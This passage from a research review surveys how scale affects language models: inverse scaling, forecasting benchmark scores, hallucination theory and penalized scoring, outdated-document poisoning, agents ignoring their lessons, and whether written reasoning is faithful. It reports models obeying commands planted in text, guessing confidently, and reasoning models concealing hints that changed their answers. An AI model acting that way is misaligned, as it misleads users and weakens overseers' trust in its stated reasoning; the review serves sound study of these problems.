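Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the two projects may share biases they missed. They also limit their conclusion to current practice, since better methods of measuring and fitting might make scaling laws for tasks more reliable. The models in the data are also small. The largest has 6.9 billion parameters, and those in the second project have at most 1 billion. Some tasks may have looked flat or trendless only because none of the models could do them yet. The 39% figure therefore comes from one collection of tasks and small models, and may not hold for the largest models of 2026.

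### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest held in 2022, invited people to find tasks on which larger models did worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 submissions, of which 11 won a prize. The organizers tested them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. For each winning task, human checkers agreed with the official answers on at least 98% of the examples they checked, so faulty answer keys do not explain the results.

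McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by their probable cause, and the table gives one example of each.

| Probable cause | Example | Right answer | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized text overrides the instruction | End the saying "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy" | heavy | fonder |
| Imitation of human mistakes | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | Yes | No |
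| An easier task resembles the real one | A beagle is *not* a type of: dog or pigeon? | pigeon | dog |
| Worked examples suggest the wrong rule | Was a bet worth taking? In the examples, good bets always won | Judge by the odds | Judge by the result |

The first two causes follow from what pretraining rewards. A larger model knows the familiar saying better and has learned more from faulty human arguments. On the beagle question, by contrast, a small model can't handle the format and guesses, so it is right about half the time. A larger model understands the question but misses the "not", so it does worse than guessing.

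This last explanation implies that a still larger model might handle the "not" correctly and recover. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As the models grew, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, improved throughout on one, and kept getting worse on four.

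On several of the six tasks where performance turned back up, the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest. Changing the prompt often helped more than increasing the model's size. With a single worked example in the prompt, the performance curves for the four tasks where larger models had kept doing worse became U-shaped or flat. When the example also spelled out the reasoning, PaLM models of every size answered the question about John's pet almost perfectly.

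McKenzie and colleagues later obtained results for OpenAI's GPT-4 on five tasks. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on logical questions like the one about John's pet, but on the altered sayings it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. Performance followed an inverted U on one of the prize tasks, in which models had to repeat or capitalize sentences without obeying commands inside them. It improved up to about 10^21 training operations and then declined, because larger models could follow the planted commands. The worst performers at large scale included models from two series tuned with human feedback.

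These results are old and don't show how a 2026 model would do. More recent evidence suggests that inverse scaling still exists but affects a minority of questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) examined open models with up to 405 billion parameters and found 115 benchmark problems on which larger models did worse. These problems made up 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark. The study reports a very large average effect on them, but part of that effect comes from selecting the problems on which larger models did worse.

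### Better forecasts and their conditions

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that researchers had called task scores unpredictable too soon. Most forecasts predict loss from computing power and then the score from loss, so the errors of the two steps compound. The team, at Apple, left out the middle step and fitted

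−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, corrected for guessing, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each task. When accuracy is high, −ln Q is almost equal to the failure rate. At 95% accuracy, for example, it is 0.051. The law then has the same form as the earlier formula for failure rates, with no error floor. The absence of a floor is an assumption: Krajewski and colleagues suppose that unlimited computing power would bring perfect accuracy, and they offer a variant for benchmarks with faulty questions.

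One study trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and forecast scores on 12 benchmarks for runs with up to 6.7 times the computing power of those used to fit the forecasts. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, but it was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems for which models have to write out their answers. In a direct comparison, forecasting loss first and then using it to predict scores often fitted the existing data better than predicting scores directly, but its forecast errors were about three times as large.

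Forecasts of task performance become reliable only once a model is large enough to do the task at all, and that threshold differs from task to task. The mixture of training text also has to stay the same. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on C4 alone, performance on code and mathematics returned to chance.

None of the 46 tasks behind the 39% figure required a model to write out a solution. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied tasks that do, using the Pythia models, an open series of up to 12 billion parameters. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and fitted it with the same kind of law plus a constant for the failures that more computing power does not remove.

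On GSM8K, the fitted exponent was about 0.12 for one attempt per problem, slightly below the 0.15 to 0.18 for Chinchilla's reducible loss. For 10,000 attempts, it was about 0.38. A model's chance of solving a problem on the first attempt may therefore improve more slowly than its chance of solving it at least once in 10,000 attempts. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and the law describes the logarithm of the success rate.

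The constant fitted in the law can imply a limit that other models exceed. When models had one attempt at each problem, the constant was about 2, which would limit Pythia-style models to solving 14% of the problems however much computing power they received. A version of the law that treats parameters and training text separately gave a constant of 3.87, which lowers the limit to 2%. Yet some of the models that Krajewski and colleagues trained solved more than half of the GSM8K problems. Those models had at most 17 billion parameters, but their training text included mathematics. Changing the training text was enough to exceed the apparent limit, which came from Pythia's training recipe and the choice of formula.

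Schaeffer and colleagues could forecast the largest Pythia model's performance well from training compute only if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of its compute. A law based on the probability that a model assigns to a correct worked solution was no more accurate overall, but its constants stayed stable over about five orders of magnitude. That probability is much closer to the task than the average loss over all text.

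In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced fixed formulas with a small network trained on the histories of other models' training runs. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. A standard formula based on loss had an average error of 3.56 points, even when given the true future loss. The network also picked the better of two training runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the formula.

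About 90% of the improvement came from using the task's past scores in a flexible model, and the remaining 10% from the losses on individual tokens. Adding the average loss gave no benefit over past scores alone. This fits the earlier argument that an average over all tokens can hide the few that decide an answer. The study covers only tasks with fixed answer options, so it is unclear whether the method works for written solutions.

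Some of the disorder at small scale may come from poor tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws for loss to models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied how many training settings, such as learning rates, they tried at each model size. They found no visible law with 4 settings per size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Even with careful tuning, small errors in the fit grow when researchers extrapolate far, so the paper recommends small experiments more for comparing designs than for predicting exact numbers.

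### Whether a task improves and whether anyone can forecast it

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Gadre and colleagues reported that performance on individual tasks was hard to predict, and Lourie, Hu and Cho accept that loss and performance are often closely related. The 39% is the share of tasks with a smooth, predictable trend, not the share that improve, because performance also improves on noisy and breakthrough tasks.

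MMLU is the clearest case of performance that is hard to predict from small models. Du and colleagues' 28 small models showed no progress on it, but their larger models improved steadily. Lourie and colleagues (2026) accept both that models with the same training text and the same loss have the same abilities and that those abilities are often hard to predict. Performance can also be easy to predict yet stop improving, because the formula for average error allows a smooth curve that levels off while the model still fails a third of the time.

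The inverse and trendless tasks, and some of the nonmonotonic ones, are therefore better evidence that failures can persist as loss falls. Among these, the altered sayings, on which GPT-4 still did badly, are more convincing than flat performance across models with fewer than 7 billion parameters.

Almost all of these forecasts concern base models, but people mostly use post-trained models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* points out that models with similar pretraining compute differ widely in reasoning and instruction following. It estimates the performance that post-training can reach for a given amount of pretraining compute, instead of a single expected score. Accuracy also doesn't measure how a model fails. Most of these benchmarks give a score of zero both for saying "I don't know" and for inventing an answer.

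## Do larger models invent fewer facts and keep to their sources?

Accuracy alone can't separate how much a model knows from how often it guesses when it doesn't know, and scale may affect the two differently. When a user supplies documents, it also matters whether the model follows them and whether it should.

### Knowing more and guessing more

The table shows four hypothetical models that were asked the same 1,000 questions. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

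| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 300 | 350 | 350 | 50% | −5 |
| Large, guesses often | 700 | 240 | 60 | 80% | 46 |
| Large, guesses rarely | 700 | 30 | 270 | 10% | 67 |
| Tiny, answers almost nothing | 40 | 40 | 920 | 4% | 0 |

The large model that often guesses gives 110 fewer wrong answers than the small one, so a user is less likely to get a false answer from it overall. But its hallucination rate is higher, so the user is more likely to get a false answer to a question beyond the model's knowledge.

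If a is the share of right answers and h the hallucination rate, the share of all questions with a wrong answer is

F = (1 − a) × h

Scale could lower F through knowledge alone, by raising a while h stays the same. Comparing h by itself can mislead, because learning can raise it. Suppose the large, cautious model learns 200 of the 270 answers it lacked. It still gives 30 wrong answers, but now out of only 100 questions it doesn't get right, so its hallucination rate triples to 30% even though it makes no new mistakes.

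### Why pretraining leads to invented facts

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that pretraining pushes models towards false statements, even if the training text contains no errors and includes many examples of "I don't know". Three of the four authors have worked at OpenAI.

Their argument starts from the idea that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. Take all plausible statements and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. A classifier sees a mixture, half of it drawn from the training text and half of it random errors, and has to label each statement as valid or not. Any language model can do this job. It labels a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem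 is

err ≥ 2 × err_class − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of false statements among those the model generates, and err_class is the share of statements it labels wrongly. δ measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to everything above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to the same statements.

The proof has a separate argument for each kind of labelling mistake. The first is accepting a false statement above the threshold. Such a statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the classifier's test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, at least twice as much. The second is rejecting a valid statement below the threshold. Statements below the threshold have the same total probability under a calibrated model as in real text. The valid ones have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, since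 each has at most 1/|E|, and the rest goes to false ones.

For example, suppose someone's birthday never appears in the training text, so a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half of its test, so err_class is 50%. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

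Pretraining keeps δ small because, if δ were not zero, raising or lowering all the probabilities above the threshold together would reduce the cross-entropy loss. The pressure to guess therefore comes from the same loss that the scaling laws describe.

The theorem also gives an estimate of how often a pretrained model will hallucinate on arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are the only one for that person. The share of items seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new, according to an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing. About 20% of further birthday questions, drawn in the same way, will then concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. Its hallucination rate should therefore be at least about 20%, apart from corrections that are small when there is a lot of text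 and there are many possible wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that comes close to this lower bound, so the bound could not be raised much in their setting.

This bound does not include the number of parameters, so for a base model, one-off facts create something like an error floor that a larger network can't remove. More text can lower the share of one-off facts by repeating them, but it also adds new ones. The bound is close to zero for the capitals of countries, which appear repeatedly in any large collection of text.

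Other errors come from the limits of the model itself, and a better model can remove them. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so after "out of" it can't distinguish the sentences and gets at least half of such cases wrong. A model that uses the whole sentence can distinguish them. They suggest a similar cause for invented references. Most publications are mentioned in several places, so facts that appear only once in the training data are a poor explanation, but a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Fabricated citations later declined, but this explanation doesn't settle how much of the decline is due to size and how much to training and search tools.

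The bound also allows a model to avoid errors by declining to answer. If the model in the birthday example always replies "I don't know", it makes no errors. It gives that reply a probability of 1 where the training text gives it 0, so δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero. In an earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that such a model fails at pretraining's basic aim of matching the distribution of text. Post-training does not have this aim. According to the 2026 paper, well-trained assistants are therefore likely to be poorly calibrated in this sense, so the theorem does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot.

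### Why finished models go on guessing

Hallucinations persist even if post-training can teach a model to abstain, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers compare models. If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, a guess with even a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. On that benchmark, admitting uncertainty may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

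Their results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show that accuracy can be misleading. They tested two OpenAI models, first with the questions alone and then with a note that wrong answers carried no penalty.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
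| o4-mini, no penalty stated in the prompt | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, no penalty stated in the prompt | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

"No penalty stated in the prompt" means that the prompt stated that guessing carried no penalty. On the plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini does slightly better, so its lower accuracy on the plain questions came from declining to answer more often. One added instruction raised GPT-5-mini's wrong answers from 21% to 77% without any change to the network. This is strong evidence that guessing depends on how the model interprets its task as well as on its knowledge.

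As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If a model has a probability p of being right, the expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

The expected score of an answer is above zero only if p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the confidence threshold t = L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. A penalty of 3 points gives a threshold of 75%, and a penalty of 9 points gives 90%. The table lists the expected scores, and a model should abstain wherever the score is negative.

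| Chance of being right | No penalty | L = 1 (t = 50%) | L = 3 (t = 75%) | L = 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The researchers tried a simple method of reducing hallucinations on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. When the questions stated no penalty for wrong answers, the method reduced wrong answers but also lowered the accuracy of all four models. Grok 4's fell from 49% to 36%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the questions stated a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the method raised all four scores. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models were so overconfident without the method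 that they had negative scores and would have done better by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model that behaves well when given one may not do so in ordinary use. Leaderboards have begun to score models on avoiding hallucinations, though. Raschka reports in *AA Intelligence Index* that the main index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on a set of factual questions and 5% to avoiding hallucinations on them.

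Abstention can't solve the problem when a model has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two similar scientists after reading a description that fitted both except for one decisive fact. Someone who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" can't be Einstein, but a model may choose Einstein anyway because the name and the theory often appear together. Across 2,925 questions and eight model configurations, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models replied with only a name. The models made many of these errors even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

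The same study tested models on 500 everyday problems, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. Hu and colleagues did not vary model size, so their results can't show whether scale helps, but they show that counting the facts a model has learned will miss some of its false answers.

### Truthfulness in small and large models

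An early test, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), used questions that invite popular misconceptions, and the largest models of the time were generally the least truthful on them. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that larger and more heavily tuned models left fewer questions unanswered, but that many of the added answers were plausible and wrong. The invented table shows this change between the small model and the large one that guesses often.

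*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) reports that the conflict between ability and truthfulness depends on model size and ends once models are large enough. The study tests 63 base models from 16 families, measuring reasoning with HellaSwag, the sentence-completion test on which forecasts from loss did poorly, and truthfulness with a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Between each model size and the next in a family, Amin divides the change in the TruthfulQA score by the change in the HellaSwag score. If the result is negative, the larger model is better at HellaSwag but less truthful.

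In most families, the result is negative at small sizes and positive at large ones. The critical size, where it crosses zero, is about 0.12 billion parameters for OPT, 1.7 billion for BLOOM, 3.5 billion for Pythia and 7 billion for Falcon. Amin found no conflict at any tested size in Phi or Qwen3, whose developers trained them on carefully selected text. The Pythia models' loss follows a single power law with no visible bend, so the loss curve doesn't show where the result changes sign.

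The early decline fits the earlier argument about imitation, but the evidence for a sharp switch at a critical size is weaker. Amin's correlation of −0.989 between the two scores comes from only eight Pythia models. The largest has 12 billion parameters, far above the supposed critical size of 3.5 billion, and such a strong negative correlation across the whole family makes a recovery among the largest models unlikely. The confidence interval for the critical size runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, so the switch may occur at a size larger than any of the models tested. The estimate for Falcon is based on three models.

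Amin also presents the OLMo family as independent confirmation of the boundary, but used OLMo's scores to calibrate it. Between 1 and 7 billion parameters, OLMo's HellaSwag score rises by 13.9 points while its TruthfulQA score stays at 31.1%. The simplest reading is that increasing the parameters sevenfold did not improve truthfulness. A further result, a positive correlation across 34 recent commercial models, compares tests of programming and science, so it does not measure truthfulness.

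The differences between model families are more informative than the exact thresholds. If one family stops losing truthfulness with scale at 0.12 billion parameters and another at 7 billion, the number of parameters can't be the main cause. Amin credits curated training text, but acknowledges that comparing two generations of Qwen models can't separate its effect from those of other changes. The study tests whether models choose misconceptions, and it can't show how often they guess because TruthfulQA's multiple-choice format doesn't let them abstain.

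### What current models know and how often they guess

Newer benchmarks measure guessing directly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software engineering. It uses the hallucination rate and net score defined above, and counts partial answers, like refusals, among the questions a model did not get right. When it appeared in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

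Scores have risen quickly since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which appeared in October, dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. The last two columns of the table, the share of wrong answers and the hallucination rate, are calculated from rounded accuracy and net scores.

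| Model | Benchmark version | Right | Net score | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 43 | 24% | about 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 67 | 12% | about 57% |

The share of wrong answers halved. By the formula F = (1 − a) × h, roughly two thirds of that reduction, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from higher accuracy and one third from less guessing. The split is approximate because the questions changed, and these figures don't isolate the effect of model size. Fable 5.2 still gives a wrong answer, instead of declining to answer, on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right.

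A model evidently does not need to be large to avoid guessing. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon share the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates 1.7 billion parameters, is third at 8%. On the September page, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. But a low rate is much less useful in a model that knows little, like the tiny one in the invented table.

Gemini 4 Carbon shows that a leading model can also be cautious. Its hallucination rate is 4%, so it can be wrong on at most about 4% of all questions, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2. Its caution also means fewer right answers. Its net score is outside the top three and therefore no higher than 64, so it must answer fewer than about two thirds of the questions correctly.

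Which of the two is better depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. The net score subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, so answering improves the expected score only when a model is more than 50% likely to be right. With a 9-point penalty, Fable 5.2's answers would give it a score of −29, which is worse than never answering, though it might have abstained more often if the prompt had stated that penalty.

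Some evidence suggests that larger models know more. In its launch article, Artificial Analysis (2025) said that Grok 4 may have had the highest accuracy at the time because of its size, which Elon Musk put at 3 trillion parameters. Anthropic's models led on net score because they guessed less. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the rankings, because net scores on the public and private parts of version 1.1 have a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models and differ by 0.2 points on average.

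Short questions are easier than much of what people ask. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) starts with 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and requires models to cite a source for each factual claim. It then asks two follow-up questions in the same conversation, where an early error can lead to others. An automated judge searches the web and reads the full text of sources to check whether they support the claims.

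When the benchmark launched early in 2026, the best configuration was Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, which hallucinated in about 30% of cases, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Without search, its rate was about 60%. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search had a rate of 38.2%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these rates don't show the best performance today. Still, web search roughly halved Opus 4.5's hallucination rate without a change in model size.

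### When the source is out of date

Documents help only if they are still valid. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed, in medicine, law, software and online platform policy. They first asked a model about each case without a document. If it answered correctly, they asked again with an outdated document in the prompt, and counted the second answer as poisoned if it no longer matched the current advice or rule.

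Larger models were more accurate on the recent changes. Qwen2.5 answered 61% of the 87 medical cases correctly with 7 billion parameters and 70% with 72 billion. Llama 3.1 improved from 64% with 8 billion to 74% with 70 billion. The best of the 12 models tested reached 90%, and all 12 did well on long-established changes.

Ahmed and colleagues found, however, that size had no systematic effect on resistance to outdated documents. They based this conclusion on comparisons of small and large open models, not on all 12 models. The table gives the poisoning rates for two of these pairs when the prompt instructed the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge.

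| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

The larger models did worse in medicine and better in software. Each rate comes from 37 to 75 questions, so many of the differences could be chance. Each model also faced a different set of questions, because only those it had answered correctly counted. Some of the failures come from following the instruction to trust the document, which a model that follows instructions more reliably will do even when the document is bad.

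Outdated documents can mislead models even without an instruction to follow them. With a neutral prompt, they overturned 37% of the smaller Qwen model's correct medical answers and 30% of the smaller Llama model's. The instruction to follow the document raised these rates to 75% and 66%. A high level of knowledge does not prevent these errors. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026, lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers after reading a single outdated document.

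When the document was up to date, the open models gave the current answer in nearly every case, including 97% to 100% of the cases they had got wrong without the document. They repeat what the text says very faithfully but can't reliably tell whether it still applies.

Ahmed and colleagues tested that decision directly in a second experiment. In each of 50 cases, they showed each model the same old document twice, once with a question date on which the advice was still valid and once with a later date. They took the percentage of cases in which the model gave the old answer with the earlier date and subtracted the percentage with the later date. A perfect model would score 100 points.

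| Model | Dates only | Expiry stated in a sentence | Expiry stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 14 | 94 | 100 |

Larger models do much better here, but only when the prompt states when the advice stopped applying. Scale did little to help them infer this from dates alone, and even the large models rarely switched to the current answer. Builders of retrieval systems can use this finding, since a database can record expiry dates. Favouring newer documents helped less. It reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, and could make results worse when they were wrong.

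### Agents that ignore their own lessons

Some AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, keep notes on earlier attempts and read them before starting a new task. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use these notes. They studied two kinds, raw experience, which consists of full records of successful attempts, and condensed experience, which consists of short lessons drawn from successes and failures. They altered each kind and checked whether the agent's performance changed, because an agent that relies on a text should do worse when the text is spoiled.

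Removing the raw records, or replacing them with records of unrelated tasks, reduced success on most tasks. Corrupting the condensed lessons made little difference, even for an agent that had only those lessons. That agent did worse on four kinds of web task when the researchers removed the lessons, but hardly worse when they replaced them with meaningless characters, so the presence of text seemed to help more than its content.

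Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with six Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models completed more tasks but were just as insensitive to changes in the condensed lessons. Each model had written its own lessons, so those of the larger models should have been better. Measurements inside the 32-billion-parameter model showed that the lessons had little influence on its output, while the record of the current task had the most.

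The study gives several reasons why it might be sensible for the agents to ignore the lessons. Many lessons were vague, and some were misleading. With lessons, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models failed some web tasks they had completed without them, mostly because a lesson had distracted the agent from its goal. On general-knowledge questions, the agents often needed no notes. A large model may also gain little from a lesson it wrote itself, because it already knows what the lesson contains.

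The experiment therefore shows that larger models complete more tasks without relying more on condensed lessons, but not how much they lose by failing to rely on them more. A harder test would give the agent a lesson that it needs to succeed and could not work out itself. The expiry dates in the study of outdated documents come close to this, and the largest models used them almost perfectly.

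## Does the reasoning a model writes down become more faithful with scale?

The agents that ignored their own lessons still completed many tasks. Similarly, a model can reach a right answer without using the reasoning it writes first. Faithfulness here means how well the written reasoning matches the process that produced the answer, not how well a response matches supplied documents. Researchers disagree about whether the written reasoning of larger models explains their answers better or worse than that of smaller models, partly because they disagree about what the usual tests measure.

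### How a right answer can have the wrong explanation

A model predicts each token from the text so far, so it can write down an intermediate result in its reasoning, often called a chain of thought, and use it later. But it may not use it. The network does a lot of calculation before it produces even one token, and this may determine the answer before the first step appears. In that case, the steps are post-hoc reasoning, a plausible derivation of an answer the model already had. Training that rewards only the final answer does little to prevent this.

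Researchers can test for post-hoc reasoning by damaging the steps and checking whether the answer changes. In one GSM8K arithmetic problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. Suppose a model writes that 50 minutes is 5/6 of an hour, multiplies by 12 and answers $10. A researcher can remove all the steps and ask for the answer immediately. If the model still answers $10, it didn't need the steps. The researcher can also change 5/6 to 4/6 and let the model continue from there. The answer will be $8 if the model relies on the written steps, or still $10 if it ignores them.

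Lanham, Brauner and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran both kinds of test on models of different sizes. How much the models relied on their reasoning varied widely from task to task. The researchers also ran two tests to find out why written reasoning helps. In one, they replaced the steps with meaningless filler, which gives the model as much room to compute but no content. In the other, they reworded the steps, which keeps the content but would destroy any information hidden in the phrasing. The results were evidence against both extra computation and hidden information as the source of the benefit, so the most likely source is the meaning of the steps.

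By Lanham and colleagues' measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. If the measure is sound, the decline in larger models is inverse scaling. They concluded that the problem of post-hoc reasoning often gets worse as models become more capable, and that a smaller model may be the better choice where faithful reasoning matters.

### Ability in disguise

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) repeated the comparison with several model families and at first found a similar pattern, with unfaithfulness increasing above a certain level of capability. But it offers another explanation, which is that larger models may give the same answer with or without the written steps because their parameters already hold the knowledge that smaller models have to write out.

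The invented figures below show how this could produce the rise and fall. The test counts an answer as faithful if it changes when the model has to answer without reasoning, and the last column gives the share of answers that do.

| Model and problems | Right without steps | Right with steps | Answers that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, easy problems | 25% | 27% | 20% |
| Medium model, easy problems | 40% | 80% | 50% |
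| Large model, easy problems | 92% | 97% | 7% |
| Large model, hard problems | 20% | 85% | 70% |

The small model can't use its own reasoning, the medium one needs it, and the large one mostly doesn't. When the problems get harder, the same large model goes from the least faithful of the three to the most faithful.

Real data show the same dependence. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, asked four models to solve 100 GSM8K problems, first with reasoning and then with the answer only. DeepSeek-v3.2 got 98% right with reasoning, and its answer changed on 44% of the problems when it had to respond without reasoning. Since nearly all its reasoned answers were right, it must have solved about 56% of the problems without written steps. Its faithfulness score of 0.44 is therefore essentially the share of problems it couldn't solve without them. A stronger model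 would score lower even if it wrote its reasoning in the same way.

### Does voting help?

Mehta mainly asked how test-time compute affects faithfulness. A common way to use more of it is to sample several solutions and take the most frequent answer, so Mehta compared 1, 5 and 20 samples per problem. Between 1 and 20 samples, GPT-5.2's faithfulness score fell from 0.54 to 0.50 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.26 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 0.27 with one sample to 0.89 with five, then fell to 0.66 with twenty. Mehta suggests that Claude overthinks when it has to produce several solutions and abandons correct first answers.

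The design can't support that conclusion. The model produced every sample from the same prompt with the same settings, and Mehta scored each one separately. Drawing four more samples can't affect the first one, so the average score should change only by chance, and with 100 problems it would rarely move by more than about 0.1. A fault in collecting or reading the answers seems a more likely explanation, because a failed or misread reply differs from the other answer and so counts as faithful. Mehta also reports the opposite of what Lanham and colleagues found about model size.

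Voting might still select for faithful reasoning. To find out, a researcher would have to compare how faithful the reasoning is in samples that gave the winning answer and in samples that gave other answers, on more than one kind of problem.

### Planting a hint

In another test, the researcher leaves the reasoning intact and adds something to the question that could sway the answer. Suppose a model correctly picks option B on a multiple-choice question. The researcher asks again and adds that a professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C and its reasoning argues for C on the merits without mentioning the professor, the explanation has left out what changed the answer.

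In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran this test on reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. Long reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee a full account. But results from two models made by different companies can't show how size affects faithfulness.

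*Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open reasoning models and compared the results with their size, measured in active parameters (those used to process each token). When a hint influenced a model's answer, the model acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model, as judged by another model, Claude Sonnet. The table shows seven of the models. Its last column comes from *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which compared the long reasoning text such models write with the answers they show users.

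| Model | Active parameters | Hint acknowledged | Working text and answer diverge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 37 billion | 89.9% | 92.5% |
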